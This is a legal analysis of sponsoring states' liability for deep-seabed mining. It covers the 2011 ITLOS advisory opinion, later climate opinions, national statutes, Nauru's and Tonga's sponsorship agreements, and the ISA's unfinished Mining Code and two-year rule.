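The chamber extended a rule on impact assessment that courts had developed for neighbouring states. In the pulp mills case between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) had held that general international law requires an assessment when an industrial project may seriously harm another country, particularly by damaging a shared resource. The chamber thought the same reasoning could apply to the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, where there may be no neighbouring state to object. General international law does not specify what an assessment must contain, but the ISA's regulations and recommendations supply much of the detail. For example, contractors and sponsors must help set up one zone to record the impact of mining and another left undisturbed for comparison.

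A state that took adequate measures to control its contractor has a defence against paying for damage the contractor causes, but this defence does not cover the state's own failure to meet a direct obligation. For example, a good inspection system would not excuse a government that never gave pollution victims a way to sue the company.

The distinction is less sharp in practice. The chamber noted that most direct obligations are duties to ensure that someone else complies with a rule, and that a state fulfils its duty to assist the ISA by exercising due diligence. A state that has made adequate efforts will therefore often have met both kinds of duty and will not need the defence.

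### When the state has to pay

A sponsoring state owes compensation under Article 139 only if it failed to carry out its own duties and that failure caused damage. Some participants argued for strict liability, under which a sponsor would pay regardless of fault. The chamber rejected this because UNCLOS exempts a state that has taken "all necessary and appropriate measures" to secure compliance. The ASIL note says this will probably disappoint some readers, but agrees that the treaty's wording weighs heavily against strict liability.

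Article 139 requires damage for liability, whereas under general international law a state can be responsible for a breach that harms nobody. The general law still applies to sponsors, so a sponsor with no controls has acted wrongfully even if its contractor causes no damage, though it owes no compensation under Article 139.

Proving that the state's failure caused the damage could be difficult. The chamber held that this link "cannot be presumed and must be proven". A claimant would have to show roughly what a competent regulator would have done and that this would have prevented the damage. The best evidence would be the sponsor's files and the company's operating records, which the claimant would not have. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice allowed Britain to rely on inference because Albania controlled the territory where the evidence was. A claimant in a seabed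 case could ask for similar treatment, but the chamber did not discuss this.

The contractor bears the main liability. If it pays for all the damage, the sponsor owes nothing more. If it cannot, the sponsor does not automatically cover the difference. Some states argued during the proceedings that the sponsor should have a "residual liability" for whatever the contractor could not pay. The chamber rejected this because, under UNCLOS, the contractor and the state are each liable only for their own breaches.

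Suppose a contractor breaks its ISA contract by discharging waste at the wrong depth and causes $200 million of damage, but has only $50 million in money and insurance. The table shows who would pay.

| Situation | Contractor pays | Sponsoring state pays | Left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state had good laws and enforced them | $50 million | Nothing | $150 million |
| The state never inspected, and an inspection would have prevented the damage | $50 million | $150 million | Nothing |
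| The state never inspected, but an inspection would not have prevented the damage | $50 million | Nothing | $150 million |
| The contractor turns out to have enough money after all | $200 million | Nothing | Nothing |

The second row assumes that a state at fault owes whatever the contractor has not paid. The chamber did not work through such a case, but it held that a liable sponsor owes "the actual amount of the damage". If the contractor has two sponsors and both are liable, a claimant can demand the full sum from either, unless the ISA's regulations provide otherwise.

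Even a liable sponsor may be unable to pay. ASIL's note puts Nauru's GDP at $34 million around the time of the opinion, so $150 million would have been more than four years of the country's output. NORI had applied to explore 74,830 square kilometres of seabed, more than 3,500 times the size of Nauru. UNCLOS does not cap the amount a sponsor can owe. The chamber observed that treaties on nuclear accidents and oil pollution, by contrast, combine strict liability with limits on the amount owed. A seabed sponsor is therefore more likely to owe nothing than a strictly liable party, but could owe more if it is at fault.

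Some damage could also go uncompensated even if nobody broke a rule. The relevant article of UNCLOS makes the contractor liable for damage from "wrongful acts". If a company followed its contract and every regulation, and mining still harmed a fishery unexpectedly, it is hard to see who would have to pay under these provisions. General international law would not help, because the International Law Commission's work on harm from lawful activities had not produced a rule making states liable for it.

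The chamber therefore suggested that the ISA consider a trust fund to compensate for damage that neither the contractor nor the sponsor has to cover. It did not discuss who should pay into the fund or how large it should be. A levy on contractors would be the obvious source, since the industry would then pay for its own accidents, but it would raise little money in the early years of mining. The ISA could also introduce stricter liability in its future rules for commercial mining.

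UNCLOS does not specify who may claim compensation. The chamber thought that claimants could include the ISA, other miners, other users of the sea, and coastal states. It added that every party to UNCLOS might be entitled to claim for damage to the environment of the high seas and the Area, because each party owes all the others a duty to protect that environment. This matters because the worst damage may occur in places that belong to no state and where nobody loses income.

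### Why a contract with the company is not enough

To satisfy due diligence and qualify for the exemption, a sponsor must adopt laws and regulations and take administrative measures. The chamber declined to draft a model law, since policy choices belong to governments, but it set some minimum requirements. National environmental rules must be at least as strict as the ISA's. The contractor's obligations must be enforceable, including after exploration ends, because the contractor can still be liable for damage then. The sponsor must also make the chamber's decisions enforceable in its territory in the same way as those of its own highest court, which may require a statute.

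Other elements depend more on the country's legal system. A sponsor might set conditions for issuing certificates, check whether an applicant has the money and technical skill for the work, and provide penalties for violations. The sponsor has some discretion, but it must act in good faith and choose measures that are reasonable, not arbitrary, and "conducive to the benefit of mankind as a whole". If it does not, its choice can be challenged before the chamber.

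The chamber concluded that a sponsorship agreement with the company is not an adequate substitute for a law. An agreement would be quicker, particularly for a small state with few lawyers, and could contain the same environmental standards and penalties. But the chamber noted that UNCLOS expressly calls for laws, regulations and administrative measures, and that a private agreement would give only the company legal rights against the state. It added that other countries might be unable to check what the state had required, because the ISA requires only the certificate. The state does not have to publish an agreement, send it to the ISA, or even have one.

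A contract has another drawback when an expensive venture has a single investor. If the company threatens to leave, the government can quietly weaken the contract, whereas it would normally have to weaken a statute in public.

Under the chamber's opinion, a sponsor's laws should be in force for as long as its company has an ISA contract, but the company can sign the contract and start work before those laws exist. The sponsor would then be failing in its duty and could not use the exemption. The ISA could ask about the sponsor's laws at that stage, but the first thorough test of their adequacy might come only after an accident.

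The ISA's Council approved the applications from NORI and a company sponsored by Tonga on 19 July 2011, less than six months after the opinion. French reports that Germany, which already had a seabed mining statute, told the Council that the judges had said sponsors should have laws for "active supervision" of contractors. The judges had said only that national measures *may* include mechanisms for active supervision. But they also held that due diligence requires vigilance in enforcement, so Germany's version is probably closer to what a sponsor would need to show after an accident.

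### Compared with Article VI

The 2011 opinion is far milder than Bin Cheng's reading of Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, under which a company's breach in space is also its state's breach. The chamber expressly rejected that result for the seabed, holding that UNCLOS does not attribute a contractor's activities to the sponsoring state. It named only two exceptions in general international law, for companies that exercise governmental powers and for conduct that a state later adopts as its own. It did not mention companies acting on a state's instructions or under its control, but nothing suggests it meant to abolish that exception.

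If a company breaks an environmental rule on the seabed despite thorough supervision, the state sponsoring it has done nothing wrong. If the same happened in space, the state would have broken the treaty on Cheng's reading, but on Curtis Schmeichel's reading the outcome would be much the same as on the seabed.

The opinion only partly supports Schmeichel's side, by making it easier to read Article VI's clause on assuring conformity as a duty of due diligence. Cheng's argument rests on the words that make states responsible *for* national activities. Article 139 of UNCLOS has no equivalent, so the chamber had no reason to consider that wording.

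A state owes less for a seabed miner it chose to sponsor than, on Cheng's reading, for a space company it never chose. One explanation is that more parties can be held to account under the seabed regime. The ISA controls mining directly, the contractor owes duties to the ISA under its contract, and either can be liable for its own wrongful acts. The chamber described the sponsor's role as subordinate for this reason. Space has no international regulator, and a foreign victim may be able to claim only from a state.

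Space lawyers who prefer the due-diligence reading can still use the opinion. Article VI requires "continuing supervision" but does not define it, so the chamber's requirements of enforceable rules, regular review of national measures and greater care for riskier activities would be a reasonable starting point for deciding whether a government had supervised a satellite operator properly.

### Due diligence in the climate opinions

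The 2011 opinion concerned states that had agreed to sponsor miners. Two later opinions on climate change considered states' obligations regarding private polluters they had never agreed to sponsor. None of the three opinions is binding.

The first came from the full tribunal on 21 May 2024, at the request of a commission of small island states. ITLOS (2024) treated greenhouse gas emissions as pollution of the marine environment, so states must take "all necessary measures" under UNCLOS to prevent, reduce and control them. The tribunal held that states must determine objectively which measures are necessary, considering the best available science, international climate rules and other factors such as a state's means. It also held, relying on the 2011 opinion, that states must act with precaution when the science is uncertain.

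This left governments less room than the 2011 test of "reasonably appropriate" measures might suggest. The chamber had already ruled out arbitrary choices, but it had little besides the ISA's own rules to compare a sponsor's laws with. For climate change, the tribunal could point to detailed scientific assessments and the Paris Agreement's temperature goals.

Open Society Justice Initiative's *ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Harm and the Marine Environment* quotes the tribunal's conclusion that the standard of due diligence is "stringent" because emissions carry high risks of serious and irreversible harm. This follows the chamber's principle that riskier activities require more diligence. The duty extends to private companies under a state's jurisdiction or control, but the tribunal accepted that holding a state accountable for their pollution would be unreasonable if the state had been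 diligent. Climate Litigation Database's *Request for an Advisory Opinion* notes that a similar standard applies to the wider duty to protect and preserve the marine environment.

States that sponsor seabed miners could try to argue for lighter duties from the climate opinion, in which the tribunal listed a state's means and capabilities among the factors that determine which measures are necessary. In 2011 the chamber had allowed for different capabilities mainly in relation to precaution. It otherwise held rich and poor sponsors to the same standard, so that companies could not seek out a sponsor held to a lower one. The 2011 ruling seems the better guide for mining, because a state can decline to sponsor a company it cannot supervise, but no state can avoid having some emissions within its borders.

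According to EJIL: Talk!'s *“Stringent Due Diligence”, Duties of Cooperation and Assistance to Climate Vulnerable States*, the tribunal considered only what states must do, not the consequences of failing to do it. It therefore added nothing to the rules on who pays.

The International Court of Justice went further in its own climate opinion, delivered on 23 July 2025 at the request of the UN General Assembly. Clifford Chance's *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025) reports that the court found that a state may breach its obligations by regulating private actors inadequately. As in seabed law, the breach is the state's failure to regulate, and the court did not treat a company's emissions as the state's own conduct.

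The ICJ's standard for duties of conduct is about as demanding as the one the chamber set in 2011. The chamber required sponsors to "do the utmost", and the ICJ expects a government to use "all means at its disposal". Under both standards, a government that makes the required effort has a defence even if the effort fails.

The court was equally strict about obligations of result. The UN climate convention requires some states to adopt policies for reducing emissions, and the court held that adopting just any policy "as a mere formality" does not comply, because the policy has to be capable of achieving its goal. The same reasoning extends easily to seabed mining, although this part of the opinion concerned neither that nor due diligence. A sponsor with an impressive mining statute but nobody to enforce it would struggle to show that its measures were appropriate for securing compliance.

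Neither opinion changes the result in the first row of the table above. If a diligent state sponsors a company that causes $200 million of damage and can pay only $50 million, the other $150 million is still uncovered. But the opinions make it harder for a government to qualify as diligent, so that row might apply to fewer sponsors.

Mondaq's *ICJ Issues Landmark Opinion on Climate Change* explains that, under the ICJ's opinion, a state that a breach has not injured can call on the responsible state to stop the breach and guarantee that it will not happen again, but cannot claim reparation for itself. The 2011 chamber suggested that every party to UNCLOS might claim compensation for damage to the Area. Given the ICJ's limit, such a claim would be safest if the money went towards restoring the seabed or to the ISA. A state with no losses of its own could still demand that a negligent sponsor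 start supervising its miner.

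## The national laws sponsoring states passed after 2011

Nauru first hoped to manage the risks of sponsorship by contract. In its 2010 proposal to the International Seabed Authority, it mentioned a suggestion from its talks with the Authority that a sponsor might avoid liability by signing a suitable agreement with its contractor. Nauru annexed such an agreement, with NORI and a company called United Nickel, to its written statement in the advisory case.

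After the chamber ruled that an agreement could not replace a law, sponsoring states needed statutes, but some were slow to pass them. NORI signed its exploration contract in July 2011, but Nauru did not pass its first seabed mining act until 2015. Tonga, whose company won the Council's approval on the same day as NORI, passed its act in 2014. Until each passed its act, both governments would have struggled to claim the defence against liability.

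The ISA's Assembly, which includes all its members, later invited sponsoring states to review their laws in light of the opinion. It also requested a study comparing national laws to identify their common elements, and the ISA published it (International Seabed Authority, 2022).

### What a statute needs to contain

A working group convened by the Pew Charitable Trusts (2020), an American non-profit, has published an annotated template law for governments drafting their own.

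To support the defence, a statute has to create a body that can refuse sponsorship and give it criteria for refusal. It also has to make the ISA's rules binding on the company in national law for as long as the company has duties under its ISA contract. Otherwise the sponsoring state's courts might be unable to punish a breach of that contract, because the state is not a party to it.

Officials also need powers to board ships and see records, and penalties large enough to matter to a mining company. Financial security, such as a deposit or guarantee, protects against a company running out of money after an accident. The government must also be able to withdraw sponsorship. This is its strongest power, because a contractor that loses its sponsor must find another or lose its ISA contract. However, withdrawing sponsorship also ends the government's control over the company.

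### Eight laws compared

| State | Main law | How a company gets permission | Powers over the company afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauru | 2015 Act; new Act in 2024 and regulations in 2025 | A seabed authority assesses the application | Financial security, inquiries into incidents, penalties, termination of sponsorship |
| Tonga | 2014 Act | Sponsorship under the Act, which a seabed authority administers | Enforcement orders, direct action if the company disobeys, revocation |
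| Cook Islands | 2019 Act | A recommendation, then a decision, on set criteria | Financial penalties; suspension or cancellation of licences |
| United Kingdom | 1981 Act, amended in 2014 | Government licence, plus an ISA contract | Inspectors, licence conditions, criminal offences, revocation |
| Singapore | 2015 Act | Licence and certificate of sponsorship | Licence conditions, backed by a general ban on unlicensed mining |
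| China | 2016 law | Government permit before the ISA contract | Inspections, fines, revocation |
| Belgium | Law of 25 May 2024 | Government sponsorship | Rules to protect people and the environment during prospecting, exploration and mining |
| Germany | 1995 Act, amended in 2010 | A regional mining office must back the application | Supervision by the mining office, fines |

The Pacific laws deal with sponsorship in the most detail. Nauru's *International Seabed Minerals Act 2015* has sections on financial security, offences by companies, and inquiries into incidents. According to UNEP LEAP's summary, sponsored companies must also take precautions and use best environmental practice, two of the duties the chamber had identified for sponsors. Tonga's *Seabed Minerals Act 2014* lets officials issue an enforcement order, act themselves if the company ignores it, and revoke the company's title.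 The Cook Islands' *Seabed Minerals Act 2019* adds a technical committee and gives the High Court jurisdiction over the part of the Act on international mining.

Singapore and Britain rely more on licensing. Singapore's Act bans deep seabed mining except under licence, and has separate provisions on licence criteria and sponsorship certificates, according to the legal news site Legal Wires. Britain amended a 1981 Act that predates UNCLOS.

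*Crafting the perfect deep sea mining legislation* (Willaert, 2020) describes these national laws as a patchwork. The ISA's rules set a minimum, but companies working in neighbouring parts of the same nodule field can face different inspectors and penalties. Germany's contractor is a federal geological agency, so the country's mining office supervises another public body, and a fine would mostly move money within the state. A private company has more reason both to fear a fine and to cut costs.

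### Sponsors with no law on the ISA's list

The International Seabed Authority's *National Legislation Database* collects laws submitted by states. Jamaica, Poland, Bulgaria and Slovakia have sponsored contractors but have no entries. Russia and South Korea have supplied diplomatic notes but no statutes. Cuba's entry contains a general mining law from 1995 and a related decree.

A blank entry does not prove that a state has no law, since Singapore and the Cook Islands also have blank entries but have detailed statutes. India's entry is blank too, but its government explores the seabed itself, so it has less need of a sponsorship law than a government with a private contractor. The National Maritime Foundation's *Assessing India's Legal Preparedness for Seabed Mining* (2024) cites the government's applications for two more exploration areas in January 2024.

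Jamaica's missing entry is the most worrying because Jamaica sponsors a private company and cannot use the defence without a statute, however closely its officials supervise the company. If Jamaica does have a statute, it could remove the doubt by sending the ISA a copy.

### What Nauru agreed with NORI

Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (2023) argued in a submission on the ISA's draft mining rules that the ISA has no power to disclose information about sponsorship agreements. Nauru's agreements with NORI are public mainly because NORI's parent, The Metals Company, is listed on a US stock exchange and has to file important contracts. The current agreement, dated 29 May 2025, is attached to The Metals Company's *Form 8-K* (2025), with some figures removed. It replaced the *Sponsorship Agreement* (2017) between the Republic of Nauru and NORI.

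| Term | 2017 agreement | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Annual fee for supervision | Amount removed; NORI had to consent to large increases | At most $500,000 in the first year, then rising by at most 5% a year |
| Inspectors' access to ships | NORI could refuse if access was impracticable or interfered unreasonably with work | No such exception |
| Conflict with Nauruan law | Agreement overrides "discriminatory" laws | Agreement overrides any conflicting law, except the 2024 Act as it stood at signing |
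| Protection against claims | Indemnity from NORI | Guarantee and "limited indemnification" from the parent company |
| Disputes | One arbitrator in Brisbane, applying Nauruan law | Three arbitrators in Singapore, applying Singapore law and international rules that protect investors |

NORI promises to obey its ISA contract, report to Nauru every year, train Nauruans and pay a fixed sum, adjusted for inflation, for each tonne of nodules it recovers. Nauru promises to keep sponsoring NORI, support its applications to the ISA and use "best efforts" to help the company raise money. Nauru therefore both supervises NORI and, in a limited sense, promotes it.

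NORI's 2017 indemnity to Nauru was worth less than it appeared. A sponsor owes compensation only for its own failures, but the indemnity was reduced to the extent that the loss came from Nauru's negligence or from a breach of its UNCLOS obligations that it had not corrected within 60 days. The indemnity therefore excluded most of the cases in which Nauru might have to pay. Nauru would also probably need the indemnity only after NORI had run out of money to pay claims. The 2025 deal improves on this second point by adding a guarantee from NORI's parent, The Metals Company, although the company itself calls the indemnity limited.

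Nauru's 2025 agreement with NORI makes it harder for Nauru to keep its rules up to date, as the chamber expected sponsors to do. If a new Nauruan law reduces NORI's benefits, the two sides must negotiate to restore them, and NORI can leave if the negotiations fail. Nauru can still pass laws that its international obligations require, but it must consult NORI first and renegotiate payments if the laws raise NORI's costs. NORI's duties to the ISA take priority over the agreement, so the ISA's minimum rules still apply, but the agreement is an obstacle if Nauru wants stricter ones.

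Nauru's government published the *Nauru Seabed Minerals Authority Regulations 2025* on 22 June, just over three weeks after signing the agreement. The agreement is subject only to the Act and regulations as they stood on the day of signing, so if one of the new regulations conflicted with it, NORI could argue that the agreement prevails. The chamber's ruling should have prevented this, since a statute is a weak safeguard if a contract can override it.

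In an emergency, Nauru can demand that NORI suspend whatever part of its work is causing the danger. Otherwise, Nauru can suspend work only for "serious persistent and wilful violations" that continue after a written warning, and only after giving NORI time to fix them. If NORI disputes the reasons, the suspension does not take effect until the dispute is resolved, possibly by three arbitrators in Singapore. The agreement does not clearly exempt emergencies from this delay. Nauru could ask a court for an urgent order, but regulators normally stop dangerous work before disputes about it are resolved.

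A material breach by NORI does not end the agreement if it causes Nauru no "demonstrable material damages", or if NORI compensates Nauru for them. If NORI destroyed a large area of seabed life that its ISA contract required it to protect, Nauru might have no right to terminate, because the damage would be thousands of kilometres away and might cost the country nothing. If Nauru did terminate, it would have to keep sponsoring NORI for a further period and help it transfer its rights to another company.

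Withdrawing sponsorship could also be expensive. If another subsidiary of The Metals Company starts commercial mining under a US permit, NORI will make yearly payments to Nauru totaling $25 million over the first five years and at least $265 million overall. The payments stop if that mining stops, or if Nauru withdraws its sponsorship without NORI's consent. Nauru also received a warrant to buy about 9.1 million shares in The Metals Company, which it can use only once that mining begins. A government in this position would find it hard to withdraw sponsorship even after a serious breach.

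Tonga's *Sponsorship Agreement* (2021) with its contractor, Tonga Offshore Mining Limited (TOML), which also belongs to The Metals Company, raises similar concerns. Most of its clause list matches that of Nauru's 2017 agreement, down to the numbering, which suggests a shared template. A legal report from the Deep Sea Mining Campaign (2023), which opposes the industry, found that the agreement generally favoured the contractor, and singled out its terms on indemnities, default and Tonga's freedom to pass new laws.

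Tonga and Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd signed a new version of their sponsorship agreement in New York on 4 August 2025, according to Matangi Tonga's *Tonga renews sponsorship agreement with Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd* (2025). PMN's *What did Tonga just sign* objected that Tongans had not seen the text. The Metals Company listed the agreement as an exhibit to a US securities filing, as it had with Nauru's. The Tonga Independent's *Seabed Mining Deal Could Leave Tonga Liable Before Earning a Dollar* reports that the agreement leaves primary monitoring to the company and, like Nauru's, requires the government to restore the company's "economic rights" after a change in the law.

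### Whether small regulators can do the job

NORI's contract area is in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule field in the eastern Pacific, thousands of kilometres from Nauru and under several kilometres of water. Nauru's inspectors have a right to board the ships and see the records. NORI must feed and house them, which makes inspection affordable for Nauru, but they would probably travel on the company's ships and rely on its instruments to see the seabed. NORI can also turn away an inspector it considers a safety risk, and comment on the inspection report before Nauru finalizes it.

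The supervision fee gives a rough idea of the budget. Five specialists at $100,000 each would use up the first year's maximum, leaving nothing for work at sea or for Nauru's work at the ISA, which the fee also has to cover. By the tenth year the maximum would be about $776,000, even if NORI had moved from exploration to full-scale mining, which requires much closer supervision. The 2017 agreement at least promised a review of the fee once NORI had a mining contract. Nauru could add its own money, but the agreement does not make NORI cover the extra cost.

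The number of inspections, refusals and penalties would be better evidence of capacity than a budget. But outsiders may find it hard to learn what Nauru's inspectors have found, because the agreement requires the inspectors to keep what they learn about NORI confidential. In 2023, the Deep Sea Mining Campaign was still urging Tonga's government to adopt comprehensive regulations under its 2014 Act and to strengthen its capacity for environmental assessment. Tonga apparently still lacked much of the detail that officials would need to apply the Act.

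Supporters of small sponsors can reply that a regulator does not need to employ every expert it uses. Nauru's 2025 regulations allow its authority to commission outside reviews of applications and consult the ISA, and its agreement with NORI allows it to send independent inspectors. Kiribati has a technical advisory committee for seabed minerals. Sponsors can also rely on the ISA. *Potential Contribution of Sponsoring State and Its National Legislation* (Xu and Xue, 2021) describes the ISA as the primary regulator and the sponsoring state as a secondary one. It would be wasteful for every sponsor to duplicate the ISA's scientific reviews.

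This works well for assessing an application, which is mostly desk work with a clear end, but less well for continuing supervision. Someone in the government still has to know which questions to ask, judge whether a consultant is right and decide whether to stop a ship that may be earning the country money. Relying on the ISA also has a limit, because under UNCLOS the sponsor is supposed to help the ISA secure compliance. If each relies on the other to watch the company, neither may do it properly.

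Nauru cannot use its small size as an excuse, because the chamber held rich and poor sponsoring states to much the same standard. But a shortage of experts may be easier to fix than the agreement, which Nauru cannot amend without NORI's consent.

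## Seabed contracts, the unfinished Mining Code and the two-year rule

Sponsoring states can rely on the International Seabed Authority (ISA) only to the extent that its powers and staff allow. Its power over a company comes mainly from its contract with that company. The ISA has signed exploration contracts since 2001, but it has not finished the rules for commercial mining. Those rules would complete the Mining Code, the ISA's name for its rules on prospecting, exploration and mining.

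### From application to contract

A company that wants to explore sends the ISA its sponsorship certificate and a plan of work, which sets out what it intends to do and where. The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), which revised the seabed rules in UNCLOS to win over industrial countries, also requires the application to include an assessment of possible environmental impacts and a programme of baseline studies to record the state of the seabed before anyone disturbs it. The applicant usually has to offer an area big enough for two mines, and the ISA reserves half for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its own mining organ.

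The Legal and Technical Commission, whose 41 members the Council elects, examines the application and makes a recommendation. The Council's 36 member states then decide. Under the 1994 Agreement, if the Commission recommends approval, the Council can reject the plan only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of its four voting chambers. Three of the chambers have only four members each, so two states in one of them can block a rejection. If the Council does not decide by the deadline, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

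A successful applicant gets a 15-year exclusive right to explore its area for one type of mineral, and priority if it later applies to mine there. It must report to the ISA every year and review its progress with the Secretary-General every five years. Contractors exploring for sulphides or cobalt-rich crusts must also give up part of their area as they learn which parts are worth keeping. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) records that Germany's geological agency gave up 75% of its sulphide area and South Korea a third of its crust area.

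The Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), a campaign group's press release, counts 31 exploration contracts held by 21 contractors with 20 sponsoring states. Seventeen of the contracts are in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. By July 2026 nobody had applied to the ISA to mine, and delegates were still discussing which standards should be ready before the first application.

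When the 15 years end, a contractor must either apply to mine or get an extension of up to five years. The Council "shall" approve the extension if the contractor has tried in good faith to follow its plan but could not finish preparing to mine for reasons beyond its control, or if economic conditions do not yet justify mining. The ISA's delay in adopting mining regulations is arguably such a reason. In July 2026 the Commission reported that many contractors had spent much less than planned and blamed the missing regulations.

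The Council extended three contracts that month, including NORI's. Greenpeace questioned NORI's good faith because the company's data had informed a sister company's application for American permits. Many governments wanted to decide on extensions separately from compliance, while Costa Rica and Chile thought a contractor's record should count. The 1994 Agreement partly supports Costa Rica and Chile, since it makes good faith in carrying out the plan of work a condition of extension. But a contractor could meet that condition while causing the ISA trouble in other ways.

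### Sanctions and self-reporting

Under UNCLOS, the ISA can warn a contractor, fine it, or suspend or terminate its contract. It can suspend or terminate a contract only for "serious, persistent and wilful" violations that continue despite warnings, or when the contractor ignores a final, binding decision in a dispute. For lesser breaches, it can fine the contractor in proportion to the offence. Except in emergencies, the ISA must give the contractor a reasonable opportunity to exhaust its legal remedies before enforcing a fine, suspension or termination. Nauru's agreement with NORI has very similar wording on suspension, so NORI has much the same protection against both of its supervisors.

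These powers are useful only if the ISA finds out about a breach. The standard exploration contract allows ISA inspectors aboard a contractor's ships, but the Commission relies mainly on contractors' annual reports. In January 2026 the Secretary-General asked 21 contractors to disclose any circumstances that could lead to non-compliance. All replied that there were none, and two called the request unlawful. NORI and its Tongan sister company have since brought cases against the ISA in the Seabed Disputes Chamber in response to its inquiry into possible non-compliance.

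The annual reports reveal some problems. The Commission found in July that most contractors were following their plans satisfactorily, but many had not properly explained how their studies would support future environmental impact assessments. The Deep Ocean Stewardship Initiative, an observer at the ISA, warned that contractors vary in how much sampling they do, which could leave large gaps in the baseline data.

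Publicity is the sanction the ISA can use most easily. The Commission has started naming contractors whose performance needs attention, and the Council wants the Secretary-General to keep naming them every year. The Council also urged sponsoring states to report breaches by their contractors and any action the states had taken in response.

### What the mining regulations would add

In July 2026 the Council worked from the third revision of a consolidated draft. The International Seabed Authority's *Updated draft indicative list of outstanding issues* (2026), which the secretariat prepared for the session, lists 12 key issues as outstanding and five on which members broadly agree. One of the five is a Seabed Mining Register, although delegates were still working out how to protect confidential information in it.

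| Subject | What the draft would add | Still open after July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | A Compliance Committee, a Chief Inspector, and inspectors who can give contractors orders | Who can issue emergency orders; how to choose inspectors; whether to announce visits beforehand |
| Environmental limits | Numerical thresholds in separate standards, and a management plan for each region | Many of the thresholds; whether to consider applications while a regional plan is under review |
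| Trial mining | A small test before a company applies, and pilot mining before commercial production | Who can skip the test; whether the Council must approve the move to full production |
| Compensation | An Environmental Compensation Fund | Who manages it and who can claim from it |
| Payments | Payments to the ISA, with periodic reviews of the rates | Whether to charge for environmental costs; how to share the proceeds |
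| Minerals covered | Rules for commercial mining in the Area | Nodules only, or every type of mineral |

An inspectorate would do the most to reduce the ISA's dependence on self-reporting. But delegates had not settled whether inspectors must avoid interfering with production, or whether they could enter a company's offices on land, where a state has jurisdiction. They also disagreed about who should issue emergency orders. Some wanted only the Council to do so, though it normally meets in March and July. Others suggested the Secretary-General, the Compliance Committee or a small group of Council members on call. For a serious leak, it would make sense to let an official or committee act within hours and have the Council review the order later.

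Germany proposed that independent experts monitor the effects of mining, at least in its early phase, and that monitoring data go straight to the ISA. Some delegations feared duplication and said it would be difficult to send data in real time. Others replied that contractors should not be the only source of data. The replies to the Secretary-General's letter support Germany's proposal, since a contractor that had broken a rule would have had little reason to admit it in its reply.

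The Seabed Disputes Chamber suggested a compensation fund in 2011, and the Council agrees that the ISA needs one. But its size will be hard to set until members agree on what contractors themselves must pay for. *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, lists liability among the issues the Council left unresolved in March. In July the United Kingdom asked for liability to be added to the list of outstanding issues, and two delegations offered to lead a working group.

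The payment rules include an "equalization measure", meant to stop contractors that pay little tax at home from gaining an advantage over those that pay more. Members broadly support it but have yet to write the detailed standard. Sharing the proceeds is harder, partly because they may be small. Oceans North, a conservation group, presented a study estimating that countries that mine the same metals on land could lose $1.9 billion in a peak year of seabed mining, far more than the ISA would earn. The estimate depends on metal prices and how much companies mine. The ISA is supposed to assist developing countries that suffer such losses, but in July the Council could not agree on how to elect the commission that would study them.

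Members also disagreed over which minerals the regulations should cover. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) quotes an observer as saying that most countries think the code is for nodules, while some think it is for everything. A code for nodules alone would be quicker to finish because delegates would not have to address the different ecosystems around hot springs and on underwater mountains.

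According to the International Seabed Authority, one of the most controversial provisions of the unfinished Mining Code sets conditions that must be met before any mining starts. Some delegations want to delete it, and the rest disagree on its wording. If the conditions were strict enough, the provision could work as a pause on mining built into the regulations.

The Council asked the secretariat to circulate a draft road map by 31 October 2026 and decided against an extra meeting that month. It will next meet from 8 to 19 March 2027. Enforcing a finished code would also take money. The ISA's revised budget proposal was about $30.7 million for 2027 and 2028 combined, and 49 members were at least two years behind with their contributions.

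### The two-year rule

The Council has to adopt mining regulations by consensus, so a single member can hold them up. But under section 1(15) of the Annex to the 1994 Agreement, a state whose national intends to apply to mine can pressure the Council by asking it to finish the regulations within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, the Council must "consider and provisionally approve" the plan of work. It would judge the plan by UNCLOS, the Agreement and any rules it had adopted provisionally.

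Nauru used the rule on NORI's behalf. The Institute for Advanced Sustainability Studies' *Two-year countdown for deep seabed mining* (2022) reports that Nauru gave notice on 25 June 2021, with effect from 9 July. The deadline passed on 9 July 2023 with no regulations adopted.

Read literally, the Agreement would now require the Council to approve an application provisionally, whatever its members thought of it. It uses the word "shall", and if the Council could refuse freely, states opposed to mining would have little reason to finish the regulations. A company with an application ready would rely on this reading.

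The legal scholar Pradeep Singh, whose analysis the institute's article summarizes, argues that the Council could reject an application because of concerns about harm to the marine environment, or because the environmental information or monitoring plans were inadequate. He thinks the deadline is not absolute and that missing it could have few legal consequences. He warns that rushing out poor regulations could do more damage than missing the deadline, by exposing the ISA to lawsuits and harming its reputation.

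Singh's reading fits the text better. If the Council had to approve every application, it would have no reason to "consider" them, and the rule would not need to specify what standards to use. But the words "provisionally approve" must also have some effect, most naturally that the Council cannot refuse an application merely because the regulations are unfinished. It could still refuse one for other reasons, such as having almost no baseline data.

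The voting rules may matter more than the wording. If the Council's usual procedure applies and the Legal and Technical Commission recommends approval, an application to mine would be as hard to reject as one to explore. If the Commission recommended against it, its supporters would have to win the Council vote. A company would therefore need to persuade the Commission first.

It is also unclear whether provisional approval would allow a company to start mining or only hold its place until the regulations were ready. The rule may no longer apply, because no application was pending when the deadline passed. However, the Agreement does not require an application to be pending on that day, so Nauru could argue that the rule covers any later one. Companies might still hesitate to test this, since investors would be funding a mine without knowing its final environmental rules or payments to the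 ISA.

### A moratorium or a finished code

By the end of July 2026, 46 countries supported a moratorium or precautionary pause on deep-sea mining. The Center for Biological Diversity names Mexico, Brazil and the United Kingdom among them. The conservation group WWF announced that Mauritius, Mozambique and the Congo had joined, according to blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026). Greenpeace and the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition also campaign for a moratorium, and more than 600 marine scientists and other experts have called for a pause until researchers fill critical gaps in knowledge.

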